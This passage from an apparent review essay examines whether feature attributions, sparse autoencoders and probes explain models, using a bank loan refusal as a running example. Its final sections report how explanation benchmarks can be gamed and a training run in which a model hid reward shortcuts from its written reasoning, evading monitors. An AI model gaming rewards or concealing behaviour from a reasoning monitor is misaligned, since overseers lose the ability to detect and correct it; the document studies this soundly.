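where *k* is the number of random copies that score at least as high as the real model. Suppose a probe for missed payments is right 90% of the time on the bank's model. If none of 20 random copies reaches 90%, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If three of them do, *p* is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the analyst can't claim that the probe found something learned.

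The test used 100 random copies for each of three probing tasks. In BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random copies only in the middle layers.

The last task was to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name, using a small Pythia model. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but a comparison with guessing would have credited them with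 much that was already in the embeddings. The choice of what to randomise is another analysis setting, because randomising the embeddings too would have tested what the whole model had learned instead of the layers' share.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model, whereas Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left it unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE to find out how much the SAE's training contributes. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature and uses them to rebuild the activation. Korznikov and colleagues froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its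 random starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

The table shows their results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, averaged over three runs. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing measures how accurately a single feature detects a concept such as a profession. In the editing test, the experimenter changes features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says Parisians speak French.

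| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random versions match trained SAEs. This is fair for the soft-frozen version's editing score and its interpretability score, which was 0.88 against 0.90 for the trained SAE, but it overstates the results for the versions with a fully frozen part, which do considerably worse on editing. Across all their models and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs of each, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two are equal.

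The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within its reach is practically zero, so it can't point straight at such a feature, but it can point partly towards one. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and training determines where that component points.

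Evidence from other SAEs also counts against the idea that directions generally stay near their random start. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about three quarters of the others. That would be very unlikely if each direction had stayed near its random start. The features that recurred in nearly every run also accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions.

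A separate experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is harder to dispute because the correct result was known. They made artificial activations from 3,200 features and gave four SAE designs the right number of features to look for. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the designs reproduced 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43% of the features. The experiment shows that an SAE can rebuild activations well from the wrong features, although real features may be correlated and these were not.

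### Whether causal tests do better

Defenders of these tools can reply that interpretability scores measure the wrong thing, because a label that fits the texts on which a feature is active shows only a correlation. *From Correlation to Cause* makes this argument and recommends changing the feature and watching the output, since a network may represent something it never uses. In an untrained copy of the bank's model, an analyst could turn the "missed payments" feature up and down and find no sensible effect on refusals.

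*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) takes this approach. After citing the negative results on SAEs, it compares methods by how many features an experimenter must edit to change a model's answer. In all three circuits tested, changing the answer took fewer edits with features built into the model's design than with SAE features. This count is better evidence than a label score because it concerns what the model does.

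Causal tests also need random comparisons, as the soft-frozen decoder's editing score shows. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a suitable one. The experimenter edits the features that supposedly carry a concept, and separately edits a random set with the same number of features in the same layers. If both edits change the answer equally, the effect came from the size of the disturbance, not from the concept.

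Even a clear effect may not explain the original decision. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a controlled edit supports a claim about the edit, but explaining the unedited computation takes further evidence. One difficulty is that the edit may produce an activation unlike any that occurs naturally. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that SAE edits are brittle. If profession and gender are correlated in the texts used to train the SAE, a feature may work as expected on similar texts and fail on texts without that correlation.

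Another option is to teach a model something specific and see whether the tool finds it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used various methods to train quirks concerning Italian food and military submarines into a model with a billion parameters. It then compared each altered model's SAE features with those of the original on 50 unrelated prompts. The share of features relevant to the quirk exceeded the noise level in only one of 12 variants, and only slightly (0.062 against 0.057). The result covers only small models and a single ready-made SAE, but the SAE features hardly showed something the models were known to have learned.

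### What passing the test establishes

An explanation of a learned decision can't be meaningful unless it depends on the trained weights. A method whose output doesn't depend on them may still reveal something about the input or the network's architecture, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge, but it gives the applicant no evidence about why this model refused her. The requirement also applies to generated explanations. For a verbalizer, the obvious check is to withhold the activation and see whether the description changes.

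Passing the scrambling test is much easier than explaining a model correctly. A program that generated new random scores for every image would pass, because its maps from before and after the scrambling would be unrelated. Plain gradients pass because they depend on what the model has learned, yet they give the applicant's late payments a score of zero.

SHAP would also pass on the bank's model, because random weights would almost certainly change the refusal scores it uses. But the applicant never suspected that the weights were random, so a more useful comparison for her would be with a copy of the model trained to refuse only people with both faults. SHAP gives the same even split for that copy as for the real model.

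## Whether feature attribution gives one answer, and what its axioms prove

According to premise 2, two analysts who explain the same model can differ only if one of them has made a mistake. But changing SHAP's baseline has already moved the applicant's scores from 0.5 to 0.3, and nobody made a mistake. The order of the features also depends on the settings. This answers a defender who replies that her two faults still tied, and that people read attributions more for the order of the features than for the numbers.

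### One product, three rankings

Suppose another of the bank's models calculates how much an applicant owes by multiplying the number of her loans, *x*₁, by their average size in thousands of euros, *x*₂. She has two loans averaging 3,000 euros, so the output is *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ = 6. The bank asks which feature matters more.

An analyst who uses the gradient gets (3, 2). One more loan of average size would add 3 to the output, and raising the average by 1,000 euros would add 2, so the analyst ranks the number of loans above the average size.

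The Shapley values, which SHAP returns or estimates, are (3, 3) if the baseline is someone with no loans, (0, 0). The first feature to move from its baseline value leaves the output unchanged because the other is still zero, and the second adds 6. Each feature moves second in half of the orders, so each gets 3.

A colleague might prefer to compare her with someone who has a single loan of 1,000 euros, a baseline of (1, 1) with an output of 1. Changing the number of loans first raises the output from 1 to 2, and changing it after the average size raises the output from 3 to 6, so the mean gain is 2. Changing the average size raises the output by 2 or 4, a mean gain of 3. The attribution is therefore (2, 3), with the average size ranked first.

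All three calculations are correct, so premise 2 is false as it stands. It might still hold for analysts who have first agreed on exactly what to compute. For *p* features, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. Integrated gradients, for an input *x* and a baseline *x*′, is

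IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ ( *x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′) ) d*t*

With the baseline at (0, 0), the path runs through the points (2*t*, 3*t*), and the gradient with respect to the number of loans is 3*t*. This gradient averages 1.5 along the path, so the attribution to the number of loans is 2 × 1.5 = 3. For this model, integrated gradients matches the Shapley values at both baselines. Both formulas use a baseline, but neither determines what it should be.

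### What the axioms settle

People often defend SHAP and integrated gradients by citing their axioms, which are properties that a method provably has for every model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) is mainly about two axioms that these methods share.

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output for the real input minus the output at the baseline. If the baseline is a whole set of applicants, the average output for that set takes its place. In the loan example, 3 + 3 = 6 − 0 and 2 + 3 = 6 − 1. The gradient isn't complete, because its scores add up to 5 whatever the baseline.
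- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Premise 2 is appealing largely because of a theorem that Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953. As Sarpong and Commey recount it, only one way of scoring satisfies completeness, a broader form of linearity and two further axioms. One gives interchangeable features equal scores, and the other gives zero to a feature that never changes anything. The proof breaks *v* into simple pieces, each of which is nonzero only when a particular group of features is present. For each piece, the other axioms require equal scores for the features in the group and zero for the rest. By linearity, a feature's total score is the sum of its scores across the pieces.

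The loan model has three such pieces. Measured from (1, 1), the number of loans contributes 1 alone, the average size contributes 2 alone, and the two together contribute another 2. Splitting the joint part evenly gives the number of loans 1 + 1 = 2 and the average size 2 + 1 = 3. Measured from (0, 0), the entire 6 is joint, so the features tie. The even split is a convention for dividing a joint part that belongs to neither feature, and it is the only one the axioms permit.

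Shapley's theorem therefore guarantees one answer for a given *v*, and the analyst still has to choose *v*. That choice covers more than the baseline. Suppose a model uses only income, and in the bank's records an applicant's postcode reveals her income exactly. To "remove" income, one analyst fills in incomes from applicants in general, and the postcode scores zero. Another fills in incomes only from applicants with the same postcode, and the postcode gets half the credit, because knowing it is as good as knowing the income. Sarpong and Commey list both among the standard definitions of absence. A researcher who reports "the Shapley value" of a feature without naming the definition has, in their view, reported an underdetermined quantity. (A bank accused of discriminating by postcode would have an obvious favourite.)

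Completeness and linearity are also not enough to choose between Shapley values and integrated gradients, since both methods satisfy them. For *x*₁*x*₂² at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are ½ and ½, because changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0. Integrated gradients gives ⅓ and ⅔, because the squared feature has the steeper slope along the path. Integrated gradients also has uniqueness theorems, but Sarpong and Commey note that each fixes the kind of method and the path in advance.

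### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that these differences trouble people who use attributions at work. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all accepted that LIME and SHAP produce numbers on different scales, but they expected the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One had seen two explanations disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against a loan denial.

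The researchers then compared six methods on eight models and four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP), the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over slightly noisy copies of the input), gradient times input, and integrated gradients. For the methods that rely on sampling, they drew enough samples for the results to settle, or far more than earlier work recommended, so chance explains little of what they found. On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the positions of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 over patches of the image, but between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad it was 0.001 over single pixels.

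In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked KernelSHAP about two thirds of the time when it was one of the pair. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Later researchers replied that many of these methods ought to disagree. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on artificial data with a known rule:

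*Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + *X*₃² + *X*₄ + noise

The second feature, *X*₂, averages 2. When it is exactly 2, an accurate network should give it a gradient of about 1, because the output rises by 1 for each unit increase in *X*₂. Gradient times input should give about 2, its contribution compared with zero. Integrated gradients with an average case as the baseline should give about 0, because *X*₂ is at its average. All three numbers are correct, but a reader could use them to argue either that *X*₂ is "important" or that it isn't.

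Koenen and Wright also reproduced the disagreement on the data about criminal defendants. There, most methods other than plain gradients ranked the features differently for a single person but largely agreed on which people should get high or low scores for a given feature.

Sarpong and Commey generalize this reply. They hold that disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a definition of absence, a baseline, a path and a way of altering the input. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then comparing definitions and baselines, then measuring the sampling error. An analyst should report that the methods disagree only if a difference remains after these steps.

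The reply accounts for much of what Krishna and colleagues measured. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is expected if the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contributions relative to a baseline.

It saves much less of premise 2, because two analysts can now differ without either being wrong, which the premise denied. Somebody still has to choose between their answers. Most people who ask for an attribution ask something like "which feature mattered most?", which does not determine what to compute, unlike a question such as "would the decision change if she cleared her debts?"

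The principle is also slightly too strong, because whether two methods disagree depends on the model as well. For a weighted sum, Shapley values, integrated gradients and the gradient times the distance from the baseline are all identical. For the product of the two loan features, gradient times input gives (6, 6), which adds up to 12, twice the model's output. An analyst can tell from this excess that the model is not a weighted sum.

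### Running the same method twice

Analysts who use the same method and choose the same settings can still get different answers if the method relies on random samples. LIME makes its altered copies of the input at random, so it fits its weighted sum to different data in each run. *Green LIME* (2025) describes this instability as the most frequent criticism of LIME and warns that a feature can count for a prediction in one run and against it in another.

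SHAP needs sampling because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. With 20 features there are more than a million. KernelSHAP evaluates only some of them and estimates the scores by regression. For models made of decision trees, a faster algorithm called TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values without sampling error. For other models, an analyst can reduce the error by using more samples. In one common scheme, halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

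Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured the noise by repeatedly explaining the same 120 predictions from a model that uses American census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run than KernelSHAP. The comparison is not quite even, because KernelSHAP used 1,500 feature combinations per explanation and LIME used 5,000 altered copies.

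Patel replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, in six different ways. KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its own noise in all six versions, but LIME's raw score did so in only two. In the other four, an analyst who compared one run on exact ages with one on banded ages could have mistaken noise for an effect. The ranking of the features hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same for the typical person.

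Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, report a less reassuring case, in which a model trained on German credit data rejected a loan application with high confidence. One SHAP run ranked the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three features. Another run on the same model and applicant ranked savings, the state of her current account and her credit history as the top three. The lists share no features, so an applicant who wanted to improve her chances would do quite different things depending on which one the bank sent her.

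In these experiments, each run drew a new background of 100 people, whose values stood in for absent features. The background is SHAP's baseline, so some of the variation comes from unintentionally explaining each prediction against a slightly different baseline. Hwang and colleagues also could not fully control how KernelSHAP sampled feature combinations, so they do not attribute all of the variation to the background. The experiments covered four datasets and several kinds of model. On the larger datasets, rerunning the explanation generally caused more disagreement than retraining the model, and on the smaller ones it generally caused less. The same was true of predictions made with high confidence.

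One remedy they tried was to summarise the background data as a few clusters. This made repeated runs more alike, but the scores could differ sharply from those computed with the full training data. Fixing the random seed has a similar drawback. The refused applicant would get the same three features every time, but only because the bank was reusing the same random sample.

Sampling noise is still the least serious threat to premise 2, because more computing power reduces it. The computation can be slow. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a single graphics processor for one SHAP run over 9,000 people. But more computing power would not settle whether to compare the applicant with someone who has no loans or someone who has one.

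### Attributions as a guide to nearby behaviour

Suppose the analysts agree on the method, the baseline and everything else, and compute the scores exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for many models, the applicant still can't use the scores to decide what to change. A model with one feature is enough to show why.

Let *x* be the size of the loan she asks for, in units of 10,000 euros. She asks for 10,000, so *x* = 1, and the baseline is 0. One model's refusal score is *f*(*x*) = *x*. Another's starts at 0, rises to 2 at *x* = 0.5, falls to 1 at *x* = 1 and keeps falling after that. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 for her application. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1 for both. For the second model, integrated gradients integrates a slope of 4 over the first half of the path and a slope of −2 over the second half, which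 gives 2 − 1 = 1.

If she asks for 9,000 euros instead, the first model's refusal score drops to 0.9 and the second model's rises to 1.2. She cannot tell from an attribution of 1 which will happen. Every complete method gives that attribution, so the agreement claimed in premise 2 would not help her.

Two models that behave identically near her application can also have different attributions. A third model might match the first for every loan above 8,000 euros but score −5 at the baseline. Its attribution would be 6, while the first model's is 1.

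Bilodeau and colleagues extend the argument to many features by building models that are sums of one function per feature. Linearity lets them treat each function separately. They choose any behaviour for the function near the applicant's value, then change the function further from that value until the attribution reaches any number they want. So for any two opposite behaviours near her application, there are always two models that have those behaviours and the same attribution.

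Now suppose she follows some rule for reading attributions, and on seeing these scores she answers "falling" with probability *q*. She gives that answer with the same probability for both models. She is right about the falling one with probability *q* and about the rising one with probability 1 − *q*, which together make 1, exactly as if she had tossed a coin. The theorem puts this in terms of medical tests:

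specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is her lowest chance of being right about any model of the first kind, and sensitivity is her lowest chance of being right about any model of the second kind.

The theorem requires that the feature can take values on either side of the applicant's, and that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood she cares about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain the bent functions. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition, but weighted sums do not, and their attributions do reveal the direction. The theorem as stated does not cover the bank's original rule, because its two features are yes-or-no, although the even split of 0.5 had the same defect there.

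The least favourable model may be one that nobody would train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at more ordinary cases. They prove that for a simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution is wrong for at least a quarter of the models when the baselines are suitably chosen. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approvals. For 20 examples from each dataset, they moved features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and recorded how the output changed. They then tested whether the attribution had predicted which direction raised the output, and whether it had predicted if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables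 of data, but no method did better than guessing on images.

The gradient does well here because it measures the slope at the applicant's own value, 1 for the first loan model and −2 for the second, which is what she needs for small changes. The same method gave zero for both of the original applicant's faults because her question was about a large change. Integrated gradients avoids such zeros by including the whole path from the baseline, but this also lets behaviour far from her application affect the score.

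Later papers have misreported this theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) cites it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem more accurately, as a conflict between those two axioms and a kind of faithfulness, but they infer that methods must disagree. The one-feature example shows that the theorem is not about disagreement.

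The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to state the question precisely and then run the model on the relevant inputs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a feature affects the output at all when it increases by up to δ. She knows that the output never changes by more than *L* per unit of the feature, and she wants to detect any effect that reaches at least ε. If she tries *n* random values in that range, she never raises a false alarm, and her chance of detecting such an effect is at least

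1 − (1 − 2ε / *L*δ)ⁿ

With *L* = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% effect on the output, each try succeeds with a probability of at least 0.4, so five tries detect the effect at least 92% of the time. SHAP and integrated gradients can still fail for models that obey the limit on how fast the output can change, so that limit does not explain the advantage of direct queries. Direct queries need many runs when features act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten features at once.

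For the refused applicant's two yes-or-no faults, the three extra runs suggested earlier are enough to determine the rule.

### Correlated features and retrained models

So far the analysts have been explaining one trained model. But banks retrain their models, and people often read a ranking of features as a fact about borrowers in general, for instance that income matters more than debt. Caraker and colleagues prove a limit on rankings used this way. Their theorem is about rankings of features by their importance across a whole model, such as the average size of their SHAP values, and it concerns three properties that such a ranking might have.

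- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model gives the first a higher attribution.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.

The theorem assumes that for some pair of features, say income and the ratio of debt to income, income has the higher attribution in one possible model and the ratio has the higher attribution in another. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say income above the ratio. A stable ranking must then keep that order for both models. But to be faithful to the second model, it must put the ratio above income. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

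Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments line by line. The central theorem needs no assumption beyond the one about the two models, but the proof does not show that real models satisfy it. Correlation is not part of the proof, but it is a reason to expect the assumption to hold, because if two features carry much the same information, a model can rely on either. When the features are perfectly interchangeable in the data, swapping them in a good model gives an equally good one with the ranking reversed, and each new training run is equally likely to produce either ranking. But two features can be correlated without being interchangeable. If income predicts repayment much better than the ratio does, every good model may put income first, and then one ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

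How often the order changes is therefore an empirical question. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset changed order in 48% of comparisons. Their formulas for predicting the size of the instability are less dependable. For models built from a sequence of decision trees, the basic formula predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, one gets 5.26 times as many splits as the other. In their simulations the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, and they advise treating the formulas as rough guides.

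Changing the type of model also changes the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same prediction, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP scores was below 0.5. Models of the same type agreed much more than models of different types, such as a tree model and a weighted sum. In one example, both types rate a defendant as high-risk, but the explanations give prior convictions as the main reason for one and age for the other.

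Thackshanaramana calls this an "Explanation Lottery", which makes it sound more arbitrary than it is. The models gave the same classification, high risk or low risk, but a change in the defendant's record may still have affected their outputs quite differently. If so, their explanations should differ, as they should for the rules that all refused the loan applicant but would have given different decisions after she cleared one fault. An auditor who explains the bank's decisions using a simpler model that makes the same ones could easily report the wrong reasons.

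This is a problem for anyone who treats a single model's ranking as a lasting fact about lending, but not for two analysts who run the same exact method on the one model the bank uses. For conclusions about lending in general, Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values across them, and reporting a tie when the averages are too close to separate. The number of models needed is about 2.71 × σ²/Δ², where Δ is the true gap between two features and σ is how much that gap varies from one model to another. If σ is three times Δ, the bank needs 25 models.

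The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but a single model made the decision about the applicant. If that model relied on income and did not use the debt ratio, an averaged explanation that ranks the two equally would be stable but would give her the wrong reason for her refusal.

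## Whether an explanation stays true when someone has an interest in what it says

The analysts who ranked the same features differently did so in good faith. Now suppose a regulator suspects the bank of refusing people because of their postcodes, and an analyst employed by the bank computes the attributions. According to premise 3, the scores do not depend on who employs the analyst.

Someone writing a bank's refusal letter can give any reason, but an analyst who has settled on a model, an application, a baseline and a formula can't choose the score. The fixed procedure removes discretion only from the calculation, and the bank controls nearly everything before that step. It trains the target model and provides the copy that the analyst examines. It selects the applications to explain and the records to compare them with, and it approves the analysis settings and the choice of method. With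 four defensible baselines and three methods that use a baseline, the analyst can choose from twelve correctly computed results, and the regulator may see only one of them.

Reporting rules reduce this freedom somewhat. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies that rely on attributions, so that readers learn the assumptions along with the scores. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) recommends that researchers report which distance measure they used, since explanations computed under different measures may not be interchangeable even when the classifiers perform about equally well. Readers still can't tell from a list of the settings used how many others the analyst tried first.

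### Nearly the same application, a different explanation

Control of the data matters because some attributions are extremely sensitive to it. Suppose another of the bank's models rates late payments (*a*) and debt (*b*) from 0 to 1, and its refusal score is the worse of the two ratings:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = max(*a*, *b*)

An applicant rated 0.80 for late payments and 0.79 for debt scores 0.80, the higher of the two. Her gradient is (1, 0), because a slight change in the late-payments rating changes the score by the same amount and a slight change in the debt rating does nothing. If the two ratings were swapped, she would still score 0.80, but her gradient would be (0, 1). Integrated gradients, measured from a clean record, would also jump from (0.80, 0) to (0, 0.80). The SHAP values would change only from (0.405, 0.395) to (0.395, 0.405), but the order of the two faults would still flip. Whoever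 decides how to round the ratings may therefore decide which fault gets the blame.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed the same sensitivity in image classifiers. They tested six attribution methods, including gradient and integrated gradients, on 100 images each, altering the images in ways a viewer would not easily notice. Every classification stayed the same, but the saliency maps came to resemble those of unrelated pictures, so a photograph of a dog could end up with the explanation for a photograph of a cat.

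The geometric reason is easiest to see in the loan model. All pairs of ratings that score 0.80 lie on a line with a right-angled corner at (0.80, 0.80). The gradient points in the direction the score rises fastest, which is at right angles to this line. Moving along the line never changes the score, but the gradient changes direction at the corner. In a network with many inputs, the points that give the same output form a surface instead of a line. In networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, these surfaces are made of flat pieces joined at similar corners.

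Smoothing rounds off the kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a curve called softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(β*z*)), which comes closer to ReLU as β grows. For networks with this curve they proved a bound:

|*h*(*p*) − *h*(*q*)| ≤ β*C* × *d*(*p*, *q*)

Here *p* and *q* are nearby inputs with the same output, *h* is the gradient scaled to length 1, and *d* is the distance between the inputs along the surface. The constant *C* depends on the network's weights, and the proof requires the gradient's length to stay above some positive minimum in that region. Halving β halves the bound on how much the explanation can change. But two vectors of length 1 never differ by more than 2, so the bound is informative only when the right-hand side is below 2. Inputs that look alike may also be far apart along a winding surface, and then the bound allows their explanations to differ greatly.

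Smoothing the loan model makes its explanation much more stable but also changes its score. The original score equals *a* + ReLU(*b* − *a*). Replacing ReLU with softplus at β = 1 makes the gradient about (0.50, 0.50) for both versions of the application. However, the smoothed model would give the applicant a score of about 1.49 instead of 0.80, so the stable explanation describes a function that the bank doesn't use to make decisions.

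Dombrowski and colleagues found that softplus smoothing with a β of around 1 worked well on images and restored the original maps. They also proved that, for a single-layer network, SmoothGrad is equivalent to this smoothing if it averages over enough noisy copies. For deeper networks, they observed only that the two methods produce similar maps. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 runs, while softplus needs one. Someone who knows about the smoothing can still try to defeat it, but the smoothed methods were considerably more resistant to manipulation than the unsmoothed ones.

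### Correct answers about the wrong cases

Controlling the target model gives the bank even more room to shape the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers have built models that make harmful decisions but produce harmless-looking attributions.

In such a case, the attribution method correctly summarises the model's outputs on certain inputs, but those outputs can still be misleading, just as an accurate court transcript can contain false testimony.

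Let *Q* be the set of inputs on which the procedure runs the model, and *R* the applications that the bank really decides. The procedure guarantees a statement about the model's outputs on *Q*, but the regulator wants to know how the model behaves on *R*. To infer one from the other, she must also assume that the model follows the same rule on both. This was true of the bank's simple rule, *a* + *b* − *ab*, because the example assumed that the rule held for every applicant. The assumption may be roughly true for an ordinary model that nobody has tampered with. It is weakest when the people who built the model also benefit from a particular explanation, which is the situation in which premise 3 was supposed to provide protection.

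Direct questions have the same problem. The three extra runs that would settle the applicant's case also use altered applications, and if the bank does these runs, she has to trust that it used the same model it used to refuse her.

### What an independent examiner would have to control

The regulator's examiner would have to make each of the choices the bank now makes. She needs the model that decides real cases. To check that a copy matches it, she can draw past decisions at random and rerun the applications. If the copy would decide 5% of cases differently, 60 random cases will reveal at least one mismatch with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If it would decide only one case in a thousand differently, she needs about 3,000 cases for the same probability. She should take the past decisions from records the bank can't edit, such as the letters applicants received. The expert in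 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* wanted a similar check.

The examiner should also choose the applications to explain and the records used as background, and write down her settings before seeing any results. Choosing the method is harder, because a fixed, published procedure stops her from adjusting the test to suit herself but also lets the bank train its model for that procedure.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, face this problem with AI developers. They propose that developers publish five indicators of how well outsiders can monitor a model through its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. They deliberately don't prescribe a test for each indicator, partly to make gaming harder. But this lets the developer choose the test, which restores the discretion that a fixed procedure was supposed to remove. An examiner who announces her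 method only after the developer has finished the model avoids both gaming and developer discretion, but the developer could train the next model with that method in mind.

Access is the other obstacle. Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. None of the companies reported all five indicators, and most of the figures came from private tests and configurations that outsiders can't easily replicate. Davies and Bearman propose giving qualified third parties the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture, and having evaluators inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, repeat the audit.

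If the examiner controlled all of this, she would at least have an attribution of the right model on real applications. That attribution would still measure only what its formula measures, and if it were split evenly between two faults, she would have to guess, as before.

### Better scores without better explanations

An explanation can go wrong when someone has an interest in what it says, even if nobody is dishonest. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it, and Hsia and colleagues showed how much this can affect the benchmarks researchers use to compare explanation methods.

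One such measure is comprehensiveness, which is how far a model's confidence falls when a tester deletes the words that an attribution highlights as the reason for the model's prediction. If the model's confidence that a film review is positive falls from 70% to 40%, the attribution scores 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. A higher score is supposed to mean that the highlighted words mattered more.

Hsia and colleagues kept the predictions and highlighted words for complete reviews the same and changed only the model's confidence on the incomplete texts that the benchmark uses for scoring. The average score rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention, a quantity inside the model that governs how much it draws on each word. The score for randomly highlighted words, which have nothing to do with the model, rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than the original scores for attention (0.18), integrated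 gradients (0.26) and LIME (0.38).

A newer set of metrics, EVAL-X, was meant to detect explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Hsia and colleagues found two simple encoding schemes that still achieve optimal EVAL-X scores.

The experiments show that the score can rise without any improvement in the explanation. The inflation was deliberate, so they don't show that honest researchers have inflated their scores by accident. But a team that trains hundreds of models and keeps the one with the best score could select for inflation without knowing it.

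### Penalties on written reasoning

Training has already made one model's generated explanations less reliable by accident. Guan, Wang and colleagues report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning has been effective for detecting misbehaviour, but warn that a change in training could undermine this method. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google where this happened. The run was meant to penalise shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, but the penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

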